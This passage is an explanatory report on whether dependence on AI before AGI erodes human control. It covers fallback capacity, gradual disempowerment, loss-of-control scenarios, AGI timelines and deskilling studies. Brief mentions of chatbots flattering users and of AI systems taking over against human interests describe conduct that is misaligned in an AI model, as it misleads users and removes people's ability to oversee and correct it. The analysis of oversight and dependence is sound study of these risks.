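# Dependence on AI Before Artificial General Intelligence: Is a Larger Risk Already Forming, and What Should Be Done Now?

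## What it means to depend on AI, and when dependence can be undone

A person, organisation or country depends on AI when it could not do something it needs to do, to an acceptable standard, without the AI it now uses. Here, AI mostly means generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and "agents" that carry out longer tasks on a computer, although some of the best evidence comes from older, simpler automation. Modern societies depend on many technologies, such as electricity, and mostly benefit from them. Some researchers think AI may turn out differently because it takes over judgement as well as labour, and a society that has handed over enough judgement may find it hard to change course. Whether they are right depends partly on who could still do the work if AI became unavailable, and how long they would need to take it up again.

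### Reliance and dependence

Reliance is a weaker condition than dependence. It means using AI for a task, whether or not one could do the task without it.

Two hypothetical accountants, Ruth and Tom, use the same AI tool to close their firms' books each month. It matches payments to invoices, proposes the entries and drafts the report. Ruth did all this by hand for ten years and still works through a full set of entries herself every quarter. Tom joined after the tool arrived and has only ever approved its output. If the tool stopped working on the last day of the month, Ruth would have to stay late to finish, but Tom would not finish at all. Only Tom depends on the tool, even though both rely on it for the same number of hours and at the same price.

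Tom never learned the skill, but people can also lose skills they once had. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes this happening at a real accounting firm. The firm used specialised software to track how its buildings, vehicles and machinery lost value for accounting and tax purposes. After seven years, it dropped the software to simplify its IT systems. Three experienced accountants, one with 15 years at the firm, told the researchers they were struggling to do the work without it, and staff had to laboriously relearn the work on the job. The study covers one firm and 25 interviews, and the software was not a chatbot, so we cannot tell from it how common such losses are. It does show that even experienced staff can lose skills, and that dependence can go unnoticed until the tool is gone.

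A small experiment with current AI found both conditions. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when ten frequent users in South Korea were asked to give up large language models, the systems that power chatbots, for four working days. Most of what they wrote in their diaries looks like reliance. Searches took longer, an English tutor had to rearrange her schedule or work late, and a graduate student put tasks off until the study was over. One undergraduate described something closer to Tom's position: she had never done her coding assignments without ChatGPT and did not think she could. But she had no such assignment that week, and said she would not have joined the study if she had, so her belief was not tested. Another participant stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. That counts as dependence only if the rougher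 emails fell below the "acceptable standard" in the definition. If they did their job, she had been relying on AI for a refinement she could do without.

Other researchers define dependence differently, which affects how their results should be read. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a paper on software engineers, defines dependence as the integration of a technology into routine practice and does not regard it as a problem in itself. By that definition, Ruth is dependent too. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) understood dependence as a mixture of constant use, delegation, and a feeling that their own abilities were fading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, is closer to the distinction drawn here. Its coding rules do not count long or extensive use as dependency, nor a preference for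 AI while other resources remain available and functional. But they also exclude heavy technical use without emotional dependence, so they could easily miss Tom.

### How widely people use AI

AI use is broad and still growing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 45% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, up from 33% in the third quarter of 2024. Daily use is much rarer, at 16% of US employees in August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among the general public, ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry, cited in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026).

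Most workers do not yet use AI for much of their work. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that, by workers' own estimates, generative AI assisted only 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) breaks jobs down into tasks and finds that fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

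None of these numbers measures dependence. The 45% figure comes from asking "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and Ruth and Tom would both say yes. A small share of hours doesn't rule out dependence either, since closing the books may take only a few days a month, but a firm cannot skip it. A survey of use cannot show how many of the people who say yes could carry on without the tool, or for which tasks.

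### What exactly one depends on

"Dependence on AI" can mean at least four things. A firm may depend on a particular model because it has spent months fitting its instructions and checks to how that model behaves. It may depend on a supplier because all its AI work relies on that supplier's service, contracts and file formats. It may depend on a country because that country's government can order the supplier to cut off access. Finally, it may depend on AI in general, meaning that nobody at the firm could do the work without it.

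On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the US developer Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, and left its other models running. Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

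A customer that depended specifically on Fable 5 had a problem that same evening. One that depended on Anthropic but could work with a less capable model could switch to another of the company's products. Customers in the United States lost the two models too, so a government's decision can affect domestic customers as well as foreign ones. Tom depends on AI more completely than any of these customers, but he would hardly have noticed, as long as another model could close his books.

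Escaping one of these dependences can deepen another. Suppose Tom's firm, alarmed by the news, sets up its software to work with any of three suppliers. Losing one of them would now barely affect the firm. But the firm also has less reason to pay anyone to practise the manual method, because an outage that would require it now seems unlikely. After a few years the firm may depend entirely on AI, though not on any particular supplier. If all three suppliers are American, it has not reduced its exposure to the US government either.

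Governments face similar trade-offs. A ministry that insists on a domestic supplier removes a foreign government's hold over its systems, but may end up with only one company to buy from. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. It reduces dependence on both the supplier and its country, at least for users with the hardware and staff to run it, but it doesn't help Tom do the accounts himself.

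### Getting out again

Dependence is much less worrying when users can undo it. Reversibility means that a user could stop using an AI system or replace it within a tolerable time and cost. It rests largely on fallback capacity, meaning the people, knowledge, tools and procedures that would let work continue if the AI were unavailable. At Ruth's firm, the fallback capacity is Ruth, her spreadsheets and a written procedure that somebody keeps up to date.

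Reversal time is how long it would take to restore acceptable work after losing the AI system. For Ruth it is an evening. For Tom's firm it might be several weeks if there are accountants to hire, and much longer if Tom has to learn the job. Whether several weeks is tolerable depends on the work. Staff will not wait that long for their wages, but work on a tax return due in the spring could wait. The same loss of skill can be reversible in one department and ruinous in another, which is a reason to assess reversal time for each task rather than for a whole organisation.

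Switching cost is the money, time and lost output it takes to move from one supplier or system to another. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a user with a system it would otherwise leave. Lock-in is different from dependence on AI as such, and a firm can have either without the other. Tom's firm has three suppliers, so its switching costs are very low, but its reversal time is long. Ruth's firm could close its books by hand tomorrow, but it is stuck with a supplier it dislikes because converting ten years of records to another format would cost more than a better product could save.

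These terms help explain why a legal right to switch a system off gives less control than it seems to. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to the machines, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative to the system.

Suppose that stopping a system costs a firm *c* per day until it restores the work by other means, and that this takes *R* days. Stopping then costs roughly *c* × *R*. A manager who finds a fault in the system and considers only the firm's own interest will leave it running as long as the expected damage from the fault is less than that amount. With invented figures of £20,000 a day and 30 days to recover, the firm will tolerate any fault expected to cost it less than £600,000. If it employs someone like Ruth and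 can recover in a day, the threshold drops to £20,000, even though the contract and the off switch are the same. This calculation probably understates the problem, because customers who wait a month may not come back, and because the damage from a fault often falls on people outside the firm, whom the manager has less reason to consider.

Stopping a system takes more than the authority to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki list five other factors: whether people can locate the process that has gone wrong, whether they can observe what it is doing, whether they can isolate the relevant parts, how heavily important functions depend on the system, and whether there is an independent fallback. They offer the list as a way to organise the problem and do not measure any of the factors. They also do not think losing the ability to stop is inevitable, because retained expertise and rehearsed procedures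 make stopping less disruptive. The accounting firm that dropped its asset software supports their view that stopping remains possible but takes more than authority. It used its right to stop and got through, but it learned how disruptive stopping would be only after it had stopped, and the software handled a single task that its staff had once known how to do.

### Why the question concerns the years before AGI

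Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, as do views on how near it is. Most discussion of humans losing control to AI concerns very capable systems that escape from their operators or turn against them, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the danger begins when such systems arrive.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that loss of control can begin long before AGI. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, a hospital that cannot admit patients when its scheduling system fails has lost some control, however limited the software. The definition is broad, and the paper accepts that losses of this kind have existed for a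 long time. The definition therefore cannot show that depending on AI is any worse than depending on the power grid. But it does let us ask whether people are losing control through the systems they use today, without first settling when AGI will arrive.

Fallback capacity costs much less to keep while the people who know the work are still employed to do it than to rebuild once they have retired or moved on. If AGI arrives, anyone who wants to refuse it or slow its adoption will have to manage with whatever fallback capacity is left. This ordinary dependence is also the starting point for gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation, without a sudden takeover.

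## The argument that today's dependence leads to a larger loss of control

If Tom's firm cannot close its books without AI, that is a problem for Tom's firm. It takes several more steps to get from there to people losing their influence over the economy and the state. The argument has five premises:

1. AI already does work that matters.
2. Using AI for that work shrinks fallback capacity.
3. As fallback capacity shrinks, the people in charge become unwilling to restrict or stop AI, even where they have the power to.
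4. Competition and better models extend the process to more of society.
5. Undoing the dependence later will cost more than preventing it now.

These premises combine claims from several works, and not every author holds all of them. Premises 1 to 3 describe how a single organisation can lose control of a system it owns. Premise 4 is needed to show that the loss would affect more than the organisation and its customers, and premise 5 is needed to show that the problem is urgent.

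Sienicki and Sienicki caution that handing decisions to AI does not by itself show that people have permanently lost influence. People may still have the right to decide, a replacement they can switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain how all of these would fail, and evidence for one step in that argument is not evidence for the next.

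### Why institutions that need people tend to serve them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail where the process might lead. It starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures have always needed people to run them, and argues that this need explains much of why these systems serve people as well as they do.

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee as their example for the economy. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and the buyer can pay for it because someone pays for her work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore have to pay people and make things people want, whatever their owners think about human welfare. People also steer the economy deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and careful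 shopping. Kulveit and colleagues think the unplanned influence people have as workers and consumers matters more, and is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever lived without it.

Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that taxes skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools. One that relies on soldiers has to be careful how it treats their families, and the soldiers may refuse an order. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security services. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as an example of what can happen when a state needs its citizens less. These states live largely on oil revenue or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but the pattern doesn't always hold. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, although it was already one and kept taxing its citizens.

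Culture has depended on human minds to carry ideas and customs, which has limited the spread of harmful ones. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without that check.

If AI did most of the work, wages would no longer be the main way money reaches people, so shoppers would have less say over what companies make. The government would collect its taxes from AI profits and lose less by neglecting its citizens. Workers could still strike, but a strike would achieve little against an employer who could do without them. For this to happen, firms and ministries would only have to keep replacing people wherever AI is cheaper or better; no AI would have to rebel.

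Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state would only move the problem if it tried to repair the economic harm by, for example, taxing AI profits and sharing out the money. Citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer depends on them. The early stages could still be pleasant, they think, since people might grow richer while their share of influence shrank, and the usual economic statistics would look healthy. In the extreme case, which they call absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to obtain basic necessities.

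Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop needing people, whereas the usual worry about dependence is that people need AI. The two are connected in the workplace, because a firm that can no longer close its books without AI has usually also stopped employing accountants like Ruth, who have lost some of their bargaining power as a result. Still, today's dependence is an early phase of the process they describe only if AI goes on to replace human work on a very large scale, and so far it assists with only a small share of working hours. Kulveit and colleagues argue from history and economic reasoning, and they do not measure how far AI has already changed any of these institutions.

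### Premise 1: AI already does work that matters

Some of the best-known critics of the wider argument accept much of this premise. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as the same broad kind of technology as electricity or the internet, and rejects the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Yet Narayanan wrote in a September 2026 post that many companies and teams had basically reached the point where AI writes all their code.

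He does not think this changed as much as people expected. The companies still need software engineers, they ship new versions only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects the same pattern elsewhere, with AI taking over any piece of work that people understand well enough to specify, and people keeping the work between those pieces, which is hard to write down but still essential.

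That is compatible with premise 1. A company that gets its code from AI has handed over important work, even if its engineers still decide what to build. The premise is weaker outside software. The St. Louis Fed's task figures suggest that it holds for particular jobs and firms, but not yet for most of the economy.

### Premise 2: Using AI shrinks fallback capacity

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for managing AI as a matter of national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect people to lose the skills they would need to take back control. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call this "enfeeblement" and class it as a risk that can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly.

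People can also stop learning a skill before AI is able to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to do the bookkeeping in five years has less reason to study accounting, and a firm that expects the same has less reason to train her. If enough people reason this way, accountants become scarce, and firms have one more reason to adopt AI. Some people do forget skills, like the accountants who struggled without their asset software, but fallback capacity could shrink even if nobody forgot anything.

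An obvious objection is that people already depend on electricity in this way. Most households in rich countries could not run for long without it, few people keep up the older skills, and hardly anyone thinks adopting it was a mistake. If dependence on AI is similar, premise 2 may be true but no cause for worry. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison to support the worry. Nobody can shut off a power grid without doing enormous harm, and they fear that AI will become just as hard to shut off.

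How reassuring the comparison with electricity is depends on how AI differs from it. A power cut is obvious, but people often need the skills they have stopped using to tell whether a set of accounts or a medical diagnosis is right. Electricity also leaves decisions to the people who use it. A country that depends on its grid can still competently debate how to change it, but a ministry that relies on AI for analysis might also need AI to assess whether it is too dependent.

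Dependence on electricity is also safer than it looks because hospitals pay for backup generators and grid operators employ engineers who know how to restart the system after a blackout. The example therefore supports keeping fallback capacity at least as much as it supports not worrying about losing it. The objection does hold for many everyday uses of AI, such as translating a menu, where the user soon notices mistakes and little depends on the result.

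### Premise 3: Those in charge become unwilling to stop it

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that shutting AI systems down would do more harm as more livelihoods come to depend on them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at the person who would shut them down, adapting a method that engineers use to find hazards in safety-critical systems. The analyst draws the system as a loop in which a controller sends commands to a process and sensors report the results. The analyst then considers how a command could go wrong: the controller might fail to send a necessary one, send an unnecessary one, send it at the wrong moment, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time.

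Many of the causes they list are mistakes or limitations. The controller may misjudge what the AI can do, or the AI may act faster than a person can respond. But in one of their scenarios, the controllers know they should restrict a system or take it offline but do not because they depend on it. The system may bring in revenue, or an essential service may stop without it. Powerful investors may resist, or managers may have staked their reputations on the project and be slow to admit it has gone wrong.

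Fallback capacity helps with some of these causes more than others. If Tom's firm rehired Ruth, it could keep closing its books after switching off the AI. But the director who told the board that the AI was the best decision of her career would still have a personal reason to keep it on. The cost of stopping, roughly *c* × *R* in the earlier calculation, should therefore include a further amount, *V*, for whatever the decision-makers stand to lose personally. Cutting the recovery time *R* from a month to a day would not reduce *V*. Premise 3 is plausible but incomplete, because an organisation could keep excellent fallback capacity and still refuse to use it.

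Barrett and colleagues wrote their scenarios as prompts for safety analysts and do not report that any has happened. Better evidence would have to come from cases where someone with the authority to stop using an AI system tried to do so, such as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

Another objection is that dependence on an AI system may be harmless if the system is trustworthy. Unwillingness to stop a system matters only if someone may need to stop it, and people board aeroplanes every day without being able to fly one.

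Kulveit and colleagues answer that society can drift away from what people want even when every AI system does exactly what its owner specified. If a hundred employers each used a reliable system to cut staff costs, together they could push down wages across a region without any of them intending to. The systems would be trustworthy from the owners' point of view, but that would be no reason for the people who lost income to feel reassured. A trustworthy system can also disappear, as Fable 5 did, however well it works.

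Trust may also weaken the safeguards that justified it. Barrett and colleagues describe a scenario in which people relax safeguards after a period without accidents, even though the lack of accidents may have been luck. Still, the objection has some merit. People need to stop a more reliable system less often, and depending on a tool may well be harmless when it does one narrow job and its owner and users want the same thing from it.

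### Premise 4: Competition and better models spread the process

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a spiral they call self-reinforcing dependence. At first, AI systems write emails and handle administration. Later they run projects, then whole departments and supply chains too complex for any person to manage. Once some firms work this way, others need more AI to keep up, and a manager who insists on checking every decision puts her firm at a disadvantage. Armed forces face the same pressure, because a force without AI might lose to one that has it. In this account, people give up control without deciding to, through a series of sensible choices that each save some time or money.

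Kulveit and colleagues add that AI has advantages over human workers that have little to do with the quality of its work. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a new employee may need years of training. Employers must also pay people at least the minimum wage and make social security contributions for them, but they have few equivalent obligations when they use AI.

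Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any of this will happen quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they say that before a new AI capability affects the economy, someone has to turn it into a product, organisations have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. Narayanan also expects people to stay in control, because the work they still do between automated tasks lets them oversee the rest.

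The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that controlling AI systems is enough without alignment. Alignment means getting the systems to pursue the goals people intend.

The figures on AI use support both sides to some extent, since many workers use AI but few use it for most of their work. Even if AI spreads slowly, that is compatible with premise 4. Factories and homes took decades to electrify, yet they came to depend on electricity completely. Slow adoption gives people more time to notice and fix problems, but more skilled workers can also retire without being replaced in that time.

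Narayanan writes that people remain in control as long as the process has enough points for oversight and there is adequate investment in human understanding and AI control. An organisation that has lost its fallback capacity will struggle to meet the condition about understanding, so if premise 2 is right, a safeguard he relies on may be weakening. He also writes that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement, could undermine human control, and he thinks regulators should target it.

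In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection, from sociology, that gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback loops in which each change makes the next one worse, but Jedlička finds hardly any loops in their account in which people's reactions slow the process. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may organise better than their predecessors because many are highly skilled professionals.

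He also expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results across regions, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does and the Chinese government controls its economy more tightly. His "social singularity" is a sudden social upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI, and it could happen before that AI arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They expect companies that profit from AI to spend money influencing policy and public opinion, and they think AI surveillance could help governments head off unrest. Jedlička considers this treatment too thin, and he has a point, because they largely assume that the forces pushing for AI will win. But his own examples are not very encouraging. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. He also predicts an "AI-loyalist" bloc of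 workers and firms who would defend AI's expansion because their livelihoods depend on it, which is close to premise 3 applied to politics.

Whether resistance works also depends on timing. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios needed their scripts. A profession that waits until employers can manage without it will have much less bargaining power. Jedlička's critique is a good reason to doubt a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment, but a weaker reason to doubt that dependence will spread through particular industries or countries where opposition is scattered or late.

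### Premise 5: Undoing it later costs more

Hendrycks and colleagues expect "irreversible entanglement", in which nobody can separate essential infrastructure from AI without risking collapse. Kulveit and colleagues also fear a loss of influence that people could not in practice reverse. Their critic Jedlička partly agrees with this premise. He stresses that early choices about a technology become hard to undo once people have built routines, investments and rules around them, even when those choices were not the best technically. One of his examples is the width of railway tracks in Britain, which Parliament settled in 1846 after a long dispute between companies.

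People can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its effects, so they do not know what to act against. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

AI's effects have already proved hard to predict, and Narayanan and Kapoor discuss some examples in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many people predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which has not happened. Few foresaw how common AI companions would become, or the harm that chatbots could do by flattering their users. Safeguards based on the early predictions would have addressed the wrong risks.

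Suppose that prevention costs *K* now, that repair would cost *L* later, and that the problem has a probability *p* of being real. Acting early costs less on average when *K* is less than *p* × *L*. Premise 5 is only that *L* is larger than *K*, which does not guarantee that *K* is less than *p* × *L*.

In an invented example, a firm that lost its accounting skills would have to spend £600,000 to rebuild them. Paying Ruth to practise costs £25,000 over five years, so it is worthwhile if the chance of needing her skills in that time is above about 4%. Refusing to use AI at all would cost the firm £400,000 in lost savings over the same period, so it would make sense only if the chance were above two-thirds. The dilemma is therefore much worse for some measures than for others. Cheap measures that keep options open can be worth taking while *p* is still very uncertain. Collingridge favoured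 decisions that people could easily correct later.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position from the other side of the debate. They want a stronger justification for restrictions based on harms that have not yet appeared, and prefer to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They discuss misuse, such as cyberattacks, rather than accountants losing their skills, but the same reasoning applies to both. A reviewer for Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not rule out early legislation on the present harms of generative AI, among which the reviewer includes the displacement of workers.

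### How forecasts of AGI change the calculation

The time available matters to this argument, and some forecasters recently decided that there is much less of it than they had thought. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's forecast timelines had shortened only slightly. The group changed its mind three months later, after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Under even the group's most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November had been less than 4%.

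Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than give up the AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is close to this report's definition of AGI, and if anything more demanding. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

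Others expect slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares popular forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a person would need. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give tasks 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are above 110. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

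These findings do not directly contradict the November forecast, which relied most on METR's estimate for a different company, Anthropic. But they show how far benchmark results can exceed performance in everyday work. Narayanan goes further and expects no sudden break even if AI can do every separate task in most office jobs. Opinions vary widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. It also devotes a section to the many sceptics.

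The sooner AGI arrives, the less time dependence has to build up, since most experienced accountants will not retire or forget their trade in a single year. But people also have less time to learn what the effects are and rebuild whatever has been lost. If AGI is ten or twenty years away, dependence can deepen further, but people have longer to observe it, train replacements and change course. Keeping existing skills in practice is sensible in both cases, whereas a new training programme that takes eight years to produce graduates helps only if AGI is further off.

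A more radical objection, based on the shortest forecasts for AGI, is that its arrival might be such a sharp break that present dependence no longer matters. If AI systems that work against human interests take over within months, Ruth's ability to close the books by hand will hardly help. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves treat runaway AI research and gradual dependence as separate routes to losing control.

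The objection is largely right about a sudden takeover, but it is less convincing about the period before one, when people might still choose to slow down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. Ordinary dependence need not prevent a pause on developing new models, because users would keep the existing ones. But it could make it harder to withdraw a model already in use that was found to be dangerous, since a government would have to consider how many hospitals, banks and ministries could get through the following week without it.

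## What happens to people's skills when AI does the work

The second premise of the argument was that using AI shrinks fallback capacity. This would happen most directly if people got worse at the work or never became good at it. Researchers have looked for both effects in doctors, school pupils, students and programmers, and have found them in some cases but not others. The results seem to depend largely on whether people still do the part of the work they learn from.

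### Losing a skill and never learning it

If Ruth gave up her quarterly practice and found five years later that she could no longer close the books properly, that would be deskilling. Tom never learned the skill in the first place, because AI has always done the work that would have taught him.

To find out whether Ruth has lost any skill, a researcher would test her without AI before she starts using the tool and again after a period of use. A lower second score would be worrying but would not prove that AI caused the drop. Ruth might be busier, or the accounts might have become harder. Ideally the researcher would also test similar accountants who never got the tool, to see whether their scores fell too.

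The same test would give the wrong answer for Tom. He knew no accounting on his first day and has picked up a little since, so his score would rise and the tool would look harmless. The researcher needs to estimate how much more he would have learned without it. That requires a comparison with other beginners who learn without AI, and the researcher should decide at random who gets it. Otherwise the keenest beginners might all choose the same method.

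In both cases the AI has to be off during the test, because Tom's accounts look as good as Ruth's when it is on.

### Experienced doctors in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots in the video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

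*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that adopted such a system in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the study could compare unaided examinations from the three months before adoption with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

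AI was not the only change between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors might have had less time or been more tired.

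The patients also differed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the patients were men, who have more adenomas than women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or older, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

Another of their results makes the cause of the drop less certain. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had found on their own before it was introduced. The difference could be due to chance, or patients in the second period could have had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the drop in the unaided rate was not caused by a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had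 already declined.

Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered if the doctors had changed their habits instead. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the AI's marker may search less actively on a day without it. The difference matters a great deal for reversibility, because a habit might take a few days to change back, while a lost skill might take months of retraining. Budzyń and two of his co-authors have since described the study as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive, in a reply to letters from other doctors, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) that has the same title as the study.

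In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. This trial used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's final result differed significantly from its starting one.

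Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once people stop using AI.

Their trial is only moderately reassuring, though. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The confidence interval for this group also includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group also had well over a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

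*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a longer study by Okumura and colleagues, who followed one centre for three years. Doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas got better. But the team included developers of the AI system, and some doctors would probably have improved over three years anyway.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, has only the Polish study as direct evidence of lost skill. Sánchez concludes that research of this kind does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. Sánchez alone selected the studies and did not aim to be exhaustive, but the conclusion seems right. Doctors who use AI on most days may well do worse on the days without it, though so far there is no good evidence that the loss lasts.

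### Learners who let AI do the practice

The evidence that people can fail to acquire a skill is stronger, because researchers have run randomised experiments. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one such experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils spent four 90-minute sessions on mathematics in autumn 2023, covering about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers.

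Pupils with GPT Base got practice grades 48% higher than the textbook group's. When they later worked without AI, their grades were 17% lower than that group's. Bastani and colleagues think these pupils had used GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice. GPT Tutor also improved practice grades and largely avoided the later loss.

The 17% is a gap between two groups of pupils and does not mean that anyone's mathematics got worse. Pupils with GPT Base may well have known more at the end than at the start, just as Tom knows more accounting than he did on his first day. The trial covered only a few hours of practice in one subject at one school. Its most useful finding is probably the contrast between the two versions of GPT-4, which suggests that getting answers too easily caused the harm and that a different design can prevent most of it.

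In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers, most of whom had been coding for at least four years. The programmers had to learn Trio, a library (ready-made code that programmers build on) for the programming language Python. Half of them had a chat assistant that could write a complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two exercises, then took a quiz without AI that covered concepts, reading code and finding errors.

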